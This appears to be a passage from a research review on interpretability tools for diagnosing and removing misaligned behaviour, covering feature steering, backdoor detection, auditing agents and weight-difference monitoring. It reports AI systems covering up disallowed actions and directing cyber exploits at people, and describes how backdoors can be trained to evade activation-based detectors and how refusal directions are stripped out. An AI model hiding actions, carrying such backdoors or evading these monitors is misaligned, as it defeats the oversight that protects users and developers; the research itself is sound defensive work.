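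Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over tokens and pairs of replies and selected the 100 highest-scoring features from a dictionary of about 2 million. They did this for two models, using 35 pairs from one that gave inaccurate health information after fine-tuning and also misbehaved more broadly, and 148 from one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. To check the estimates, they steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new replies.

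Many of the features could reduce the misbehaviour in the misaligned model or cause it in an aligned one. The method found more such features, with larger average effects, than a search for the features whose activations differed most between the two models. This is further evidence that looking for large changes in activation is a poor substitute for testing causal effects.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to an aligned model increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest increases for any feature the researchers tested. They call it the "provocative" feature, and it is most active on emotionally charged political writing.

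The increase in misalignment is ambiguous because steering with this feature produces aggressive and extreme language, which a grader would probably call misaligned even if the original misbehaviour had another cause. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model is a better test of whether the misbehaviour depends on it. Showing that the misbehaviour has been removed would also require testing the model on new formats and measuring how easily it relearns the behaviour.

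### Backdoors

A backdoor is easier to remove when the engineer knows its trigger. Researchers who knew the trigger and had the poisoned training data have removed backdoors from models that process images. They compared activations with and without the trigger to derive a backdoor direction, then removed that direction from the weight matrices.

The user of a downloaded model usually has neither. Harabor and colleagues point to more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals. The tools researchers use to repair models can also weaken their safeguards. Most of the abliterated models come from individuals, and all of them differ in weights from their originals, so a difference in weights does not indicate a backdoor.

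Harabor and colleagues steered models with a probe direction that came from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post about detecting hidden behaviour. It did no better than random directions, and no single steering strength switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Multiple-choice benchmarks missed some of the damage, so an engineer who relied on them could approve a repair that had made the model worse.

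Another approach works backwards from the bad action to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They learned steering vectors that make the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse autoencoder features to work out what the trigger might mean. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also requires the investigator to know what the backdoor does.

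*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A related post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes how an attacker can train a model so that its activations on poisoned prompts match those of a clean model. The activations can't match all the way to the output, because the output has to change, but they could match at the layers a defender is most likely to inspect.

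A sweep may be difficult even when the trigger is known. One kind of poisoned prompt in the same post is an ordinary question rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang. The trigger is the style of the whole prompt rather than any single token, and a plain version of the question will rarely have the same number of tokens.

### Behaviours that a sweep cannot isolate

A sweep needs a run that shows the behaviour and a matched run that does not. If a model behaves well on almost every input and does serious harm on a few, nobody may know which inputs to use. Some researchers have responded by optimising a steering vector on a single input instead of collecting a large set of contrasting prompts. They still need one input where they can promote or suppress the behaviour, and a vector fitted to one example may not work on others.

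Long tasks can involve many decisions, so they have no single output to measure. Lindsey (2026) mentions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. To study such an episode, an experimenter can cut the transcript just before the decisive action and measure the model's preference for that action over a harmless one. But the plan may already be in the transcript by then, in which case the sweep will mostly find components that read it. Even if an edit blocks the final action, the model may still pursue the same goal by other means.

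Resampling replies from one prompt, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did, could help locate the point where good and bad replies diverge. This method works only if the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on that prompt.

### Test models with unusually readable traces

Many of these experiments use models that researchers have fine-tuned on narrow data to produce one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that success on such models will carry over to others. It examined 33 test models built on 7 base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

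The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions.

The averages showed what the training had been about. For the cat-loving model, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten highest-ranked tokens, though the text was unrelated to cats. An auditing agent built on GPT-5 used these results to try to identify the purpose of each model's training. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

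The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When they removed the average difference from a model's activations, the model did worse on its own fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

The 33 models include versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad medical advice, the same kind of model as in the experiment with 17 heads. This fine-tuning makes a small, uniform change to the model, and copying activations from the original may be enough to outweigh it. Broad post-training changes much more, and the earlier version of the model lacks the abilities that post-training added. In earlier experiments with base and instruction-tuned models, copying activations between the two often produced incoherent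 text.

A better test of a removal method would mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so that the behaviour has to persist without the constant trace. Even then, the researchers cannot rule out other artificial features of narrow training.

### Maps for diagnosis and auditing

A map that doesn't help remove a behaviour can still help explain why a model misbehaved. Lindsey argues that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for this purpose, because investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it.

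Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions in a set correctly. When each question came with a statement of harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The score alone could not show whether the model was withholding the answers or didn't know them.

The researchers traced the failure to attention. Features that detect harm, at the positions where attention heads read, interacted with a refusal feature at the position where they write, which lowered the heads' attention to the correct answer. Steering against this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, which showed that the model still had the knowledge. The explanation predicted an intervention that worked, which is the important test for a diagnosis. It doesn't also have to hold after the model is retrained.

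Internal evidence can also help an auditor who does not know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean. 凤凰网 reports the results for the 58, each of which the auditor examined three times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
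| Outputs and steering, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

These results probably overstate what an auditor could do with a commercial model. Many of the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning of a kind that leaves readable traces, and the method compares each model with its base version. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits against descriptions of the training, which would not be available in a real audit.

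*weight diff svd for llm monitoring* uses a simpler method. It breaks down the difference between a model's weights before and after training into main directions, then monitors activity along them. In three models that had undergone unlearning, it detected the use of supposedly unlearned content in 36% to 95% of cases, with false alarms about 2% of the time. This fits the finding that some unlearning methods work like a trigger, since a monitor can detect a model's distinctive response to forbidden content.
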